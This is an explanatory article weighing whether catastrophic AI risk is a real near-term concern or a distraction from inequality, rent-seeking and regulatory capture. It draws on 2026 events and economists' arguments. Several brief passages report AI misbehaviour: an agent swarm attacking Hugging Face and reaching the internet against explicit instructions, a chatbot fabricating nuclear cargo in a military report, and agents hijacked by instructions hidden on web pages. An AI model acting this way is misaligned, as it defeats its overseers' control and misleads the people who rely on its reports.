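# Is AI risk a near-term concern, or a distraction from inequality, crony capitalism and rent-seeking?

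## What the dispute is about

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) contributes to mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Some researchers and company heads think this risk is large and near enough to justify slowing the technology down. Critics, including economists, left-wing activists and free-market conservatives, answer that such warnings draw attention away from who gains money and power from AI, who loses them, and which firms win favours from government. Both the warnings and the criticism go back years, but they reached a mass public together in September 2026.

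### September 2026

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. He had spent three years on pretraining, the first stage in building a language model, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Both are frontier developers, companies that train the most capable AI models. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards superintelligence, an AI system that outperforms humans at most kinds of intellectual work. He added that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the ...". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what their makers intend, replied publicly that Coxon was right, and put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at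 more than 10 percent. A day later the resignation post had over 115 million views, as Mills reported in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026).

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. On 12 September he went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies must slow the improvement of their models, with outside evaluators checking them and governments helping them to coordinate. His reasons were AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI and an incident in July in which a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, agreed the same day. So did Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, as Samrat X and Sharma recount in *The men building AI want us to fear it. We should*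 (2026). Infobae reports that Musk had first suggested Coxon's thread was a coordinated operation.

Many people found all this suspiciously convenient. Adam Kinzinger, a former Republican congressman, wrote that he was not going to call the affair staged, but that he knew "a convenient sequence of events" when he saw one. It bothered him that public fear was followed by the biggest companies in the industry uniting behind rules that they could afford to follow but startups could not. On the right, David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, told Amodei and Altman that they were themselves the frontier and could slow down whenever they liked. In a post reprinted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he wrote that if they insisted on their preferred regulation first, the public would recognize it as "just another bid for regulatory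 capture". On the left, Richard Seymour used the term "criti-hype", meaning criticism that relies on hype and adds to it. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), he argued that an industry that calls its product powerful enough to end humanity is also calling it worth an enormous investment.

The sequence alone does not prove much. Rivals who agree overnight may have struck a bargain, but the same event may also have alarmed them, and the July attack was such an event. Amodei cites it at length, and Altman wrote that pacing had been "a primary topic" of discussion inside OpenAI for weeks, according to Zee News' *It can take over the internet*. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had also announced their bill to ban superintelligence some days before Coxon's posts. Nor did the whole industry agree, since Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed an industry-wide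 slowdown, as The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate* notes. A weaker form of Kinzinger's suspicion is still plausible, because an executive can be honestly alarmed and still choose the remedy that suits his company best.

Kinzinger believes that AI could be dangerous, but he objects to the people who warn about it. Other critics who call AI risk a distraction mean something quite different, and some mean several things at once.

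### Four claims in one word

The Los Angeles Times column *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) denies that AI is about to wipe out humankind and also complains that warnings distract from job losses and the environmental damage of data centres. Either statement could be true without the other. People who call AI risk a "distraction" may be making one or more of four separate claims.

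The **truth claim** is that catastrophic AI risk is small, remote or unfounded. Sara Hooker, an AI researcher who co-founded the company Adaption, makes this claim about extinction, telling NDTV in *Extinction Not A Credible Risk* that it does not keep her up at night. Testing the claim requires evidence about what AI systems do, how fast they improve, and whether people can correct them. It can be true on its own. If the real chance of catastrophe were one in 100,000, Coxon would be badly mistaken but could still be sincere, and newspapers could still cover wages as fully as before. A government might even rank that tiny chance above inequality, much as it might pay to track asteroids, because the loss would be total.

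The **cover claim** is that elites invoke AI dangers to protect or enlarge their own wealth and power. Sacks makes it, and so does The Contrarian's *The Other AIs*, which calls the fear of a murderous AI "mighty convenient" for those who sell the technology. This claim about motive can be true on its own. Suppose a large drug company lobbies for strict trials of a hazardous class of drugs because its smaller rivals cannot pay for them. The company is acting selfishly, but the drugs are still hazardous, patients' other complaints get as much attention as before, and the trials deserve to come first. Samrat X and Sharma reach the same conclusion about AI, that its bosses may be trying to fool the public and that the technology may also kill the public.

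Sincerity complicates the cover claim more than its supporters or critics usually admit. Seymour doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say. He argues that the belief serves as a licence to build the technology, because people who fear that somebody reckless will build it conclude that they had better build it themselves. That argument concerns the belief's effect, while the cover claim as defined here also requires a purpose. A junior researcher's sincerity neither proves nor disproves his employer's purposes.

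The **crowding-out claim** is that talk of AI catastrophe reduces attention or resources for present harms, whatever the motive behind it. Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute after leaving Google, told CNN that hypothetical scenarios about autonomous machines push algorithmic discrimination and the concentration of power into the background, according to Fakti.bg's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue*. The evidence would be counts of things like news stories, hearings and grants. For example, a Senate committee with one free day before the recess might drop a hearing on biased hiring software because honest scientists persuaded its members to spend the day on an AI danger that is real and deserves priority. Present harms would then lose attention even though nobody had been deceived.

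The **priority claim** is the judgement that inequality and abuse of economic power deserve attention before catastrophic AI risk. It can be right even if the danger is grave, the warnings are honest and the press covers all of these issues. For example, a small country might have no influence over AI companies abroad, but have a monopoly at home that overcharges every household and enough votes in parliament to break it up. Parliament would then have good reason to deal with the monopoly first.

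Each of these claims needs its own evidence. Showing that an executive profits from fear of AI does not make a disaster less likely, and the executive's proposed rules could be bad even if the danger is real.

### Rents and favours

Much of the argument about economic power depends on four terms that are easy to confuse. *Economic rent*, a wider idea than rent on a flat, is income above the minimum needed to get someone to do the work or make the investment. Suppose a taxi driver would do the job for $200 a day but no less. The city caps the number of taxis, fares rise, and she now takes home $260. The extra $60 is rent, because she would have driven without it. Over 300 working days, that comes to $18,000 per driver, so passengers in a city with 100 such drivers pay $1.8 million a year in rent.

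*Rent-seeking* means spending effort to obtain rent through rules or favours instead of producing something of value. If the 100 drivers pay a lobbyist $300,000 a year to defend the cap, the spending makes sense for them because the cap is worth six times that, but the city gets no extra taxi rides for the money.

Now suppose that the city's taxi commission learns everything it knows about the trade from existing drivers, turns away every new applicant and gives passenger safety as the reason. This is *regulatory capture*, which means regulation that serves the regulated industry, or its largest firms, and harms the public. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) gives the historical example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and in 40 years never approved a new trunk carrier (a major long-distance airline). Kinzinger argues that capture can happen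 without bribery, because when an industry grows complex enough, only its own leaders understand it well enough to write the rules, and they write rules that suit them. Still, a rule that helps established firms may also help the public, so a large company's support for a rule is only a reason to examine it more closely.

*Crony capitalism* is the same pattern across a whole economy, where business success depends more on closeness to government than on competition. A builder or banker in such an economy gains more by befriending the mayor than by improving the product.

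A large profit may be compensation for risk rather than rent. An investor who expects to lose everything on nine of ten ventures will back them only if the tenth could bring a very large return. To work out how much of an AI company's profit is rent, we would need to know the smallest profit for which its backers would still have invested, which nobody can observe directly.

Inequality can also grow with no rent involved. Suppose a warehouse owner replaces ten packers, each paid $40,000 a year, with robots that cost $250,000 a year. He saves $150,000 a year. If he faces strong competition, he will have to pass most of that on to his customers in lower prices. The packers are worse off because a machine now does their work more cheaply, whereas the taxi passengers are poorer because of a rule. Lifting the cap on taxis ends the rent but does nothing for the packers, who need other work or some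 share of the gains, perhaps through taxes and benefits. The two sources of inequality can also combine, since a warehouse owner with robots and no competitors can keep the saving for himself.

Lobbying and monopoly would exist without language models, so talk about AI could plausibly distract from them. It is harder to call such talk a distraction from job loss through automation. Where AI replaces workers, the harm is an effect of AI, and anyone who worries about it is already worried about what AI systems can do.

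### Two meanings of "near-term"

People on both sides call their own concern the near-term one. Critics of the warnings usually mean harm that is happening now. In Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026), Branko Marcetic argues that nobody needs to wait for a future catastrophe to see damage. The leading example in The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* is Lavender, an AI tool that the Israeli army used to draw up lists of people to kill in Gaza, according to the journalist Yuval Abraham. Lavender did what its users wanted, so it is not a case of loss of control, in which AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them and those people cannot reliably correct or stop them.

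Those who warn of near-term risk mean a catastrophe that could happen within years. They do not say that today's systems could cause human extinction. Coxon told CNN that there is no such risk right now, and Hubinger said the same of current models. They fear the next few steps in AI development, and their dates and outcomes vary a good deal. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would be a historic disaster but well short of extinction. Coxon told the Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. Hubinger's figure of more than 10 percent covers a decade.

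A person can consistently accept both kinds of near-term concern, or only one, but they call for different kinds of evidence. Investigators can document a present harm, whereas a catastrophe within years is a forecast based on trends, theory and smaller incidents such as the July attack. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work that underlies modern AI, called 10 percent "not an unreasonable estimate" in a BBC interview and added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate.

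### The main positions

Hooker argues that the catastrophe is not a credible prospect, and President Trump has called fears of an AI takeover a "hoax". Critics of corporate power argue that talk of a dangerous technology hides political choices about who receives the income from AI and who bears its costs. Free-market critics such as Sacks believe leading firms use safety warnings to seek protection from competitors. The economist Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate, thinks AI's capabilities are real but that companies train it to pursue poor measures of success. The result, in a comparison Infobae reports, is like a powerful car whose steering and brakes do not work. Coxon and others believe the danger is real and close, regardless of who warns of it, and David Krueger of the University of Montreal concludes that governments should agree internationally to stop all frontier development indefinitely.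 From the left, Leigh Phillips argues in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026) that the industry exaggerates but the risk is still serious. Others count concentrated wealth and power among the dangers of AI itself, because a few people who controlled the most capable systems might be able to make their advantage permanent.

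## The view that talk of dangerous technology hides political choices about income

Before ChatGPT, economists complained that robots were blamed for the effects of political decisions on wages, a claim that can be partly tested with data. Critics of the AI industry later made a similar complaint about talk of extinction.

### Krugman on robots and wages

In 2019 the economist Paul Krugman attended a conference on lagging wages and found that many participants assumed robots were a large part of the problem. He disagreed in a column that the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette carried that March. By "robot" he meant any technology that does work people used to do, and he accepted that such technology had destroyed many jobs. Between 1950 and 2000 American coal production almost doubled while the number of miners fell from 470,000 to fewer than 80,000. But until the 1970s most workers' wages had risen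 along with productivity despite such upheavals, so he argued that something else must have broken the link.

Krugman's main evidence was labour productivity, the amount that an average worker produces. Suppose 100 workers in a factory make 1,000 chairs a week, or 10 each. If new machines let the owner make the same 1,000 chairs with 60 workers, output per worker rises to almost 17. Something similar happened in the coal industry, where output per miner rose roughly elevenfold in 50 years. If machines had been replacing workers on that scale across the whole economy, national productivity would have soared. But in a second column, which the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette carried in October 2019, Krugman pointed out that productivity had risen less than half as much between 2007 and 2018 as in the previous 11 years.

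Krugman blamed wage stagnation largely on politics, which he said had weakened workers' bargaining power. Over half a century, the federal minimum wage had fallen by a third after inflation, while productivity had risen 150 percent. Unions covered a quarter of private-sector workers in 1973 but only 6 percent by 2019. Canada, which uses much the same machines, was still about as unionized as the United States had been in 1973. His strongest example is truck driving, which paid a third less than in the 1970s. Automation can hardly explain that fall, since machines had not replaced drivers, but the disappearance of union contracts can.

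The Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, had questioned the technological explanation some years earlier. In *Don't Blame the Robots* (2013), which it published with the Center for Economic and Policy Research, Larry Mishel, Heidi Shierholz and John Schmitt assessed the theory of job polarization, which holds that computers take over routine jobs in the middle of the pay scale and so widen the gap between the top and the bottom. Baker, in *Intellectual Property and Inequality*, cites their paper to support his view that such theories have not survived scrutiny.

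In March, Krugman called talk of robots "a diversionary tactic", a way to avoid facing how the system was rigged against workers. In October he called it a diversion "in effect", a weaker charge, because talk can divert attention without anyone intending it. He wrote this after a Democratic presidential debate in which a CNN moderator said that automation could eliminate a quarter of American jobs in ten years. The study she had in mind projected only that a quarter of jobs would face high exposure to automation over several decades. One candidate, Andrew Yang, had built his campaign on the premise that automation was destroying jobs on a large scale and that everyone should receive a stipend in response. Krugman wanted the candidates to discuss the power of the wealthy and large-scale public investment instead.

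He gave good reasons to doubt that robots had held wages down, but much weaker ones to think that the belief served as a diversion. An ordinary mistake would explain the belief just as well, since self-service checkouts are easier to notice than changes in labour law.

### Baker on patents and copyrights

Dean Baker, an economist at the Center for Economic and Policy Research, also thinks that politics decides who gains from technology, but he is more interested in the top of the income scale. *It's Not the Technology* starts with the example of Bill Gates, who Baker says might still be working for a living without copyright protection. Making one more copy of Windows costs next to nothing, and if anyone were free to copy it, competition would push the price down to that cost. Because copyright law forbids this, Microsoft can charge far more than a copy costs, and the difference goes to its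 owners and staff.

Likewise, if every manufacturer could freely copy a robot, it would sell for about what it cost to build, and nobody would get rich from its design. Fortunes from such designs depend on rules that keep copies expensive. Legislators and courts can change those rules, and have mostly made them stricter. Since 1980 inventors have been able to patent software, business methods and life forms, and Congress has lengthened copyright on music, films and books from 55 years to 95.

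Baker's clearest numbers are for medicines. The maker of Sovaldi, a hepatitis C treatment, listed it at $84,000, while a good generic copy cost $500 in India. He estimated that Americans were spending more than $450 billion a year on prescription drugs that would cost less than $80 billion in a free market. The $370 billion gap was almost 2 percent of GDP, and he thought that adding medical equipment, software and other protected goods might double or triple it. In his paper on intellectual property, he made a broader estimate that patents, copyrights and similar protections accounted for more than $1 trillion of the whole economy in 2018, or 5 percent of GDP, and he thought $2 trillion very plausible.

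Not all of that money is economic rent, since part of it pays for research that companies would not otherwise have done. For instance, if the government had to spend an extra $100 billion a year to replace the drug industry's research, the saving on drugs would shrink from $370 billion to $270 billion. Baker replies that the public could pay for research upfront, as it already does through the National Institutes of Health, and then let anyone make the product. He also finds no clear evidence that stricter rules have sped up productivity growth. That finding helps in judging whether the extra protection was worth its cost, but it does not show how much innovation would continue without any protection.

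Baker's argument explains large fortunes better than it does lost jobs. In the earlier example of the warehouse owner who replaces ten packers with robots, weaker patents would make the robots cheaper. The robot maker would earn less and customers might pay less, but the owner would have even more reason to dismiss the packers. A government that followed Baker's advice could reduce inequality at the top while causing workers further down to lose their jobs sooner.

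It is also unclear how much weaker patents and copyrights would spread the gains from AI. A frontier developer can keep its best model on its own servers, where rivals cannot copy it even if patent law allows them to. Rivals would still need enormous data centres to train their own.

### What the economists' critics answered

The CNN moderator's figure came from a study by the Brookings Institution, another Washington think tank. Brookings' *Automation isn't the only trend affecting workers* (2019), by the same researchers, agreed with Krugman that the moderator had misrepresented the study. It also gave up any claim that automation was new or accelerating. It argued that automation hurt workers more than before because the country had dismantled much of what once helped people change jobs. In the late 1940s, which Krugman called the start of a golden age for American workers, the G.I. Bill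 helped returning soldiers learn civilian skills, unions were stronger and employers were less concentrated. By 2019 American spending on retraining and job matching was at a record low as a share of the economy.

This reply leaves the two sides little to disagree about. Brookings wanted more bargaining power for workers, investment in struggling regions and a benefit for people who lose their jobs to economic change. Much of that could have come from Krugman's own list. So talk of automation does not have to distract from politics. It does when people treat the effects of machines as inevitable, which is what Krugman was objecting to.

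The productivity figures are strong evidence against mass replacement of workers, but machines can widen pay gaps without it. Suppose that over a decade machines replace one worker in 20, and that all the displaced workers come from routine jobs, which employ a fifth of the workforce. If total output stays the same and the displaced workers find no other work, output per remaining worker rises by about 5 percent, or half a percent a year. Slower productivity growth elsewhere in the economy could easily hide that gain. Yet a quarter of routine workers would have lost their jobs, and the rest would have to compete with them for the work that is left.

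According to elDiarioAR's *El debate sobre la amenaza existencial de la IA esconde riesgos*, Daron Acemoglu calculates that companies will be able to automate only about 5 percent of tasks profitably over the next decade, and that productivity will rise by 0.55 percent. Despite this small gain, he expects more jobs to disappear in the medium and long term if companies keep designing AI to imitate workers.

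Bargaining power and automation also affect each other. An employer who could buy a machine can more easily refuse a raise, so the machine can weaken a union before it replaces any members. If the union does win a large raise, the employer has more reason to buy the machine. This makes it hard to assign one share of inequality to politics and another to technology. Truck driving remains a strong case for Krugman because automation played so little part in it, but for the same reason it is weak evidence about factories and offices, where machines did arrive.

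### Krugman in 2026

Krugman's columns were about the previous 40 years, and he allowed in 2019 that robots might one day take everyone's jobs. By June 2026 he was writing a series of primers on AI and incomes. One of them, *Technology, Capital and Skills* (Krugman, 2026), returned to the English economist David Ricardo, whom he had cited in 2019 to show that worry about machinery was nothing new. This time he was more interested in Ricardo's change of mind. In 1819 Ricardo told Parliament that machines would not harm workers, but two years later he wrote that they often did.

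Ricardo feared what economists now call capital-biased technological change, in which new technology raises the demand for capital and lowers the demand for labour. Suppose a country earns $100 billion a year, of which workers receive $60 billion and owners $40 billion. New machines raise the total to $110 billion, but employers need fewer people, so total wages fall to $55 billion.

Krugman wrote that he was somewhat less pessimistic about this prospect than he had been a few months earlier, and more sceptical of extreme scenarios. He was more worried that AI would reduce the reward for many traditionally valuable skills. Neither view contradicts what he wrote about the years before 2019, but he now regards the technology itself as a possible cause of inequality. Critics who want to dismiss worries about AI and jobs can therefore no longer rely on his old columns.

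### From robots to extinction

In 2023 critics extended this complaint to a one-sentence statement by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of executives and researchers had signed it, including Sam Altman of OpenAI. The linguist Emily Bender replied in The Atlantic's *AI Doomerism Is a Decoy* that such language made the product seem more powerful. Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the encrypted messaging app Signal, called it a "ghost story" that hijacked attention from the problem regulators needed to solve.

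Bender's objection is about what investors and customers come to believe about the product, while Whittaker's is about what regulators neglect. Either effect could occur without the other, since a warning might impress investors while regulators kept enforcing privacy law, or distract regulators without bringing in any money.

In Slate's *A.I. Doom Narratives Are Hiding What We Should Be Most Afraid Of* (2023), Whittaker accepted that people such as Geoffrey Hinton were sincere in their warnings, but she worried that focusing on a distant future helped the few corporations that could afford to build large AI systems. She argued that these corporations trained their systems on data from surveillance, and that institutions then used the systems for sensitive decisions with almost no testing or accountability.

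Some evidence supported the 2023 version of this view. Days after asking the Senate for regulation, Altman said that OpenAI might leave the European Union if the EU's new AI rules were too strict, though he soon withdrew the threat. He invited suspicion by asking for rules in general while resisting those about to take effect. But Altman had written about the danger of AI before he helped found OpenAI, so he did not invent it to sell ChatGPT. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent researchers in the field, told The Atlantic that with an existential risk "we may have one chance, and that's it".

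Whittaker's technical judgement has held up less well than her political judgement. She said in 2023 that newer models had "just more data and parameters", with no fundamental step change in how they worked. Even if she was right about the designs, systems can become much more capable without a new design. Three years later, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's platform.

The critics also disagreed about what should replace the talk of extinction. Whittaker told Davies (2023), in *‘My concerns are more about people, institutions than the tech’*, that European governments could ban surveillance-based advertising just by strictly enforcing the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Companies would then have less reason to collect personal data, and the data they already held would be less useful for AI. The Atlantic's alternatives included public documentation of training data, antitrust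 law, and enforcement of existing civil rights and intellectual property laws. Baker, who wants weaker copyright because it enriches owners, would object to the intellectual property enforcement. Many critics of AI companies want to enforce copyright against them because they train their models on other people's work, and this disagreement would remain even if the talk of extinction ended.

### Present harms and their evidence

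By November 2025 Whittaker was warning about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. An agent needs access to a person's messages, passwords or bank details, and an attacker can steal these by hiding instructions to the agent on a web page. She told Nolan (2025), in *Signal’s president warns AI agents are an existential threat*, that companies were recklessly building agents into operating systems. She said they had spent so much on data centres that they had to keep investors happy every quarter, and were bypassing their own security teams to do it. This danger comes from the technology itself, and safety researchers blame much the same economic pressure for reckless development.

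That month, El Louadi (2025) recast the decoy argument as a ranking of risks in *Humanity in the Age of AI*. He placed job displacement, bias and concentrated power on the first level, as observable harms, and superintelligence on the second, as speculation. He argued that talk about superintelligence sends money to the wrong problems, lets dominant firms pose as the only credible guardians of safety, and persuades the public to tolerate present harms.

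His division is not as clear as it seems, because his chief evidence of job displacement, that more than 300 million jobs are "at risk", is itself a forecast. He also argued that people should lower their estimate of the likelihood of near-term catastrophe because nobody had observed AI improving itself without human direction. That is reasonable up to a point, but a ranking based only on what has already happened will always put an unprecedented disaster last, however large it would be.

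In September 2026, during the argument over Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, Branko Marcetic offered a more careful version in Jacobin. He argued that AI was already doing immense harm because it was full of errors and institutions trusted it anyway, though he did not deny that a future superintelligence could threaten humanity. That spring, according to CNN, an analyst at an American special operations command used a chatbot to write a report on a Chinese ship in the Middle East, and the chatbot invented a cargo of nuclear weapons components. The military prepared to board the ship, and planes had already taken off when officials looked into the report and canceled the operation.

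Whittaker used the same case in October, when she told the BBC that a system which nearly starts a war with false intelligence cannot count as superintelligent (Correio Braziliense carried the interview in Portuguese as *Executiva que comanda o Signal contesta previsões de 'apocalipse de IA'*, 2026). She is surely right, but a system does not have to be superintelligent to cause a catastrophe. Marcetic notes that fighting between the United States and China could turn nuclear and threaten the survival of the species. On the definition used here, a chatbot's part in such a war would be a catastrophic AI risk, so his best example of a present harm was also a near miss of the kind of disaster he thought people were too fixated on.

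Both writers also cite an American missile strike on a school in Iran, which killed scores of schoolgirls. Marcetic reports that military staff had used Maven, a targeting system made by Palantir, to do hours of work in minutes, and had assumed that it would flag errors in the underlying intelligence. Palantir replied that there was no evidence its software was responsible. Either way, the episode supports the critics' demand that people check a machine's output before acting on it.

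Marcetic's claim that the public is forgetting such harms is harder to accept. He relies on reports about the Chinese ship in CNN and about students' dependence on AI in the New York Times and the Washington Post. All of them appeared in the same two weeks of September when he thought extinction was drawing attention away from these harms. A proper test would need counts over a longer period, but these few articles at least show that large news organizations could cover both subjects at once.

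The Nation published a different argument, that fear of disobedient AI distracts from AI that obeys. According to Yuval Abraham, besides Lavender, the Israeli army used a system called "Where's Daddy?" to track people it had marked for death and bomb them once they had entered their family homes. Both systems would work just as before if researchers solved loss of control completely and every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted. This is the left's best reason for refusing to let safety researchers define "safe AI", and it holds even if those researchers are right about extinction.

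Richard Seymour goes further in his Jacobin essay and argues against the idea that AI could have dangerous goals at all. He says a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat does. In his account, researchers describe a system as if it wanted something because that is convenient, but then start treating the imagined want as a real cause that can lead to further wants, such as staying switched on, and this makes human decisions look like the machine's.

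His warning about language is fair, since OpenAI's staff decided how to train and test the agents that attacked Hugging Face. But a machine doesn't need to want anything to be dangerous, as when a faulty thermostat burns a house down. Phillips, who also writes from the left, notes that the agents accessed the internet against explicit human instructions. Even if a company is fully to blame for such an event, it can still be unable to prevent another.

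Phillips compares sceptics who have heard too many false prophecies to the villagers in the fable of the boy who cried wolf, in which the wolf finally comes. He wants unions and government regulators to confront the danger together, which would give workers a say both in how companies use AI and in how companies guard against disaster. AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on automated decisions, had already taken a position between the two camps. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) took long-term risks seriously but thought that extreme predictions, hopeful or fearful, weakened the governance of AI, and they wanted the debate to focus on accountability.

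### Acemoglu on who controls AI

Speaking in Oxford about his new book on liberal democracy, Acemoglu said that killer machines could not be ruled out but were not the main threat. According to elDiarioAR, he worries most about lost jobs, rising inequality and the erosion of democracy, and he thinks the debate about existential risk hides other issues.

One of these political choices is who controls the technology. Acemoglu likes the phrase "loss of control" but uses it to mean that voters and elected governments lose their say because a handful of companies develop AI to automate work and centralize power. That could happen even if every system followed its owners' instructions perfectly.

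The other is how limited AI still is. Acemoglu says that it has barely affected employment so far and has not visibly raised productivity, and that people should be a little sceptical when Musk, Altman or Amodei call their own technology extraordinary. That scepticism is sensible, but productivity is a poor measure of what the best systems can do. He says himself that AI is spreading slowly through the economy, so a system can be dangerous in a laboratory years before most offices have found a use for it. The attack on Hugging Face by AI agents did not depend on AI having raised productivity.

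Acemoglu would rather discuss the kind of AI that companies build. An AI tool could show an electrician how others had solved a problem with the same equipment, or show a teacher which topics a class finds hardest. Such tools would make skilled workers more useful, and he expects employers would then want more of those workers. He doubts the leading companies will build them unprompted, because they earn their money from advertising and from selling services to customers who want to spend less on staff.

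## The view that safety warnings are a bid for protection from competitors

Most critics on the left want governments to restrain AI companies. Free-market critics fear that new rules would mainly restrain those companies' rivals.

### Why an industry might want regulation

WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that after the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown, President Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* finds an answer in the economist George Stigler's 1971 paper *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, which argues that an industry usually acquires regulation for its own benefit. If a rule costs each of 100 million customers $2 a year and brings ten firms $20 million each, the firms will hire lobbyists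 to defend it, while few customers will hear of it.

Stigler listed four favours an industry may want from government: money, barriers to new competitors, restraints on substitute products, and help in fixing prices. Critics have accused AI companies of seeking something close to each.

In 1983 another economist, Bruce Yandle, explained how such rules win public support. When a town bans liquor sales on Sundays, Baptists support the ban because they think drinking is wrong, which gives politicians a respectable reason to pass it. Bootleggers support it because they make money when the legal shops have to close. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* applies the comparison to AI. But the Baptists in Yandle's story are sincere, and they may even be right about drink. An executive who fears AI and owns shares in an AI company could have both motives.

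A company can gain from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule hurts its rivals more, an effect economists call raising rivals' costs. A large bakery that pays $1 million a year for a new inspection still gains if the requirement drives three small bakeries out of business and their customers bring it more than $1 million a year in profit. Mark Zuckerberg described this effect in 2018, when Congress was considering rules for social media. According to Reason's *The Age of Stupid—and Self-Serving—AI Regulation Is Here!* (2026), he said that a company as large as Facebook had the resources to follow more rules, while a smaller company just getting started might struggle.

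### What Amodei proposes

Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* asks companies to improve their models more slowly, but not to stop training them. Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He believes that spending an extra year or two on safety research now could greatly reduce the risk.

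His plan starts with placing outside evaluators in each company, from groups such as METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do and that investigated the attack on Hugging Face. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), evaluators would get desks, badges and company computers, and could publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but not findings just because they were unfavourable. The company has promised to accept evaluators whatever its competitors do.

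Amodei also wants companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. He thinks regulation covering every American frontier developer would work best. But he says in The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* that laws take time, so he wants companies to begin voluntarily. Because competitors who agree to slow down may break antitrust law, he asks the government for a "narrow waiver".

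The last part of the plan is to seek agreements with China. The New Indian Express describes four possible levels, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. In the meantime, Amodei would restrict China's access to advanced chips and stop its companies from copying American models.

He writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage. To his critics, that is the giveaway.

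### The cartel charge

A cartel is a group of competitors who agree to limit production or raise prices instead of competing. Sacks told Amodei and Altman to stop pretending that the government had to suspend antitrust law so that they could form one, according to a column by Erick Erickson in Townhall. (Erickson says that Anthropic's own Claude wrote almost all of the column, so its factual claims need particular care.)

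The American Conservative suggests a motive for the warnings. Frontier developers spend huge sums on training because each fears that the others will overtake it. Suppose three companies each earn $50 billion a year and spend $40 billion of it on training, leaving $10 billion. If only one cut its training budget to $20 billion, it would soon have a worse model and fewer customers. If all three made the same cut, customers would have no better model to switch to, and each company would keep $30 billion.

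Three companies that honestly wanted more time for safety research would make the same agreement. To tell the two motives apart, an investigator would have to look at what the companies did with the time and money they saved, whether they also discussed prices, and whether a newcomer could still catch up.

Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust agencies. In The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, he says he is very suspicious of companies that ask for both new regulations and an antitrust exemption, because the regulations would keep new competitors out. The Trump administration later called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, which describes the exemption companies sought as broad. That is hard to reconcile with Amodei's word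 "narrow".

Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, argues that "capture" is the wrong word because big business created the regulations and had no need to capture them. He calls the result "regulatory robbery". His argument later gained some support when Anthropic shared its own draft of a federal safety law with members of Congress, which it had done by November, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). But this was one of several competing proposals, and companies in every industry send drafts to legislators.

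Opponents of monopoly also criticized the request for an antitrust waiver. Hanley and Rao (2026) call it a "ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, though they propose a way for companies to hold safety talks. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, weakened the case for a waiver by saying that the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for weeks and did not need one. Several experts cited an earlier statement by the antitrust authorities that companies may share information about cybersecurity. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

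This criticism is stronger against a waiver for sharing information than against one for agreeing on speed. Two companies can warn each other about a security hole and still compete as hard as before, but if they agree to release no new model until March, they stop competing until then, at least on that product. Lehane was talking about safety discussions, so his statement does not settle whether rivals may agree to slow down.

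A bill by Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, is the more modest proposal. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, which relies on Bloomberg's reporting, says the bill would let companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data. Bloomberg's source said lawmakers had added it to the annual defence bill. As described, the proposal would not let companies agree on how fast to develop AI.

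Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, for allegedly agreeing to slow AI. The Sherman Act is the main American law against cartels. The plaintiffs relied on the companies' public statements, and a statement like "I agree with Dario" falls well short of a binding agreement. Still, further meetings between the companies could add to their legal risk.

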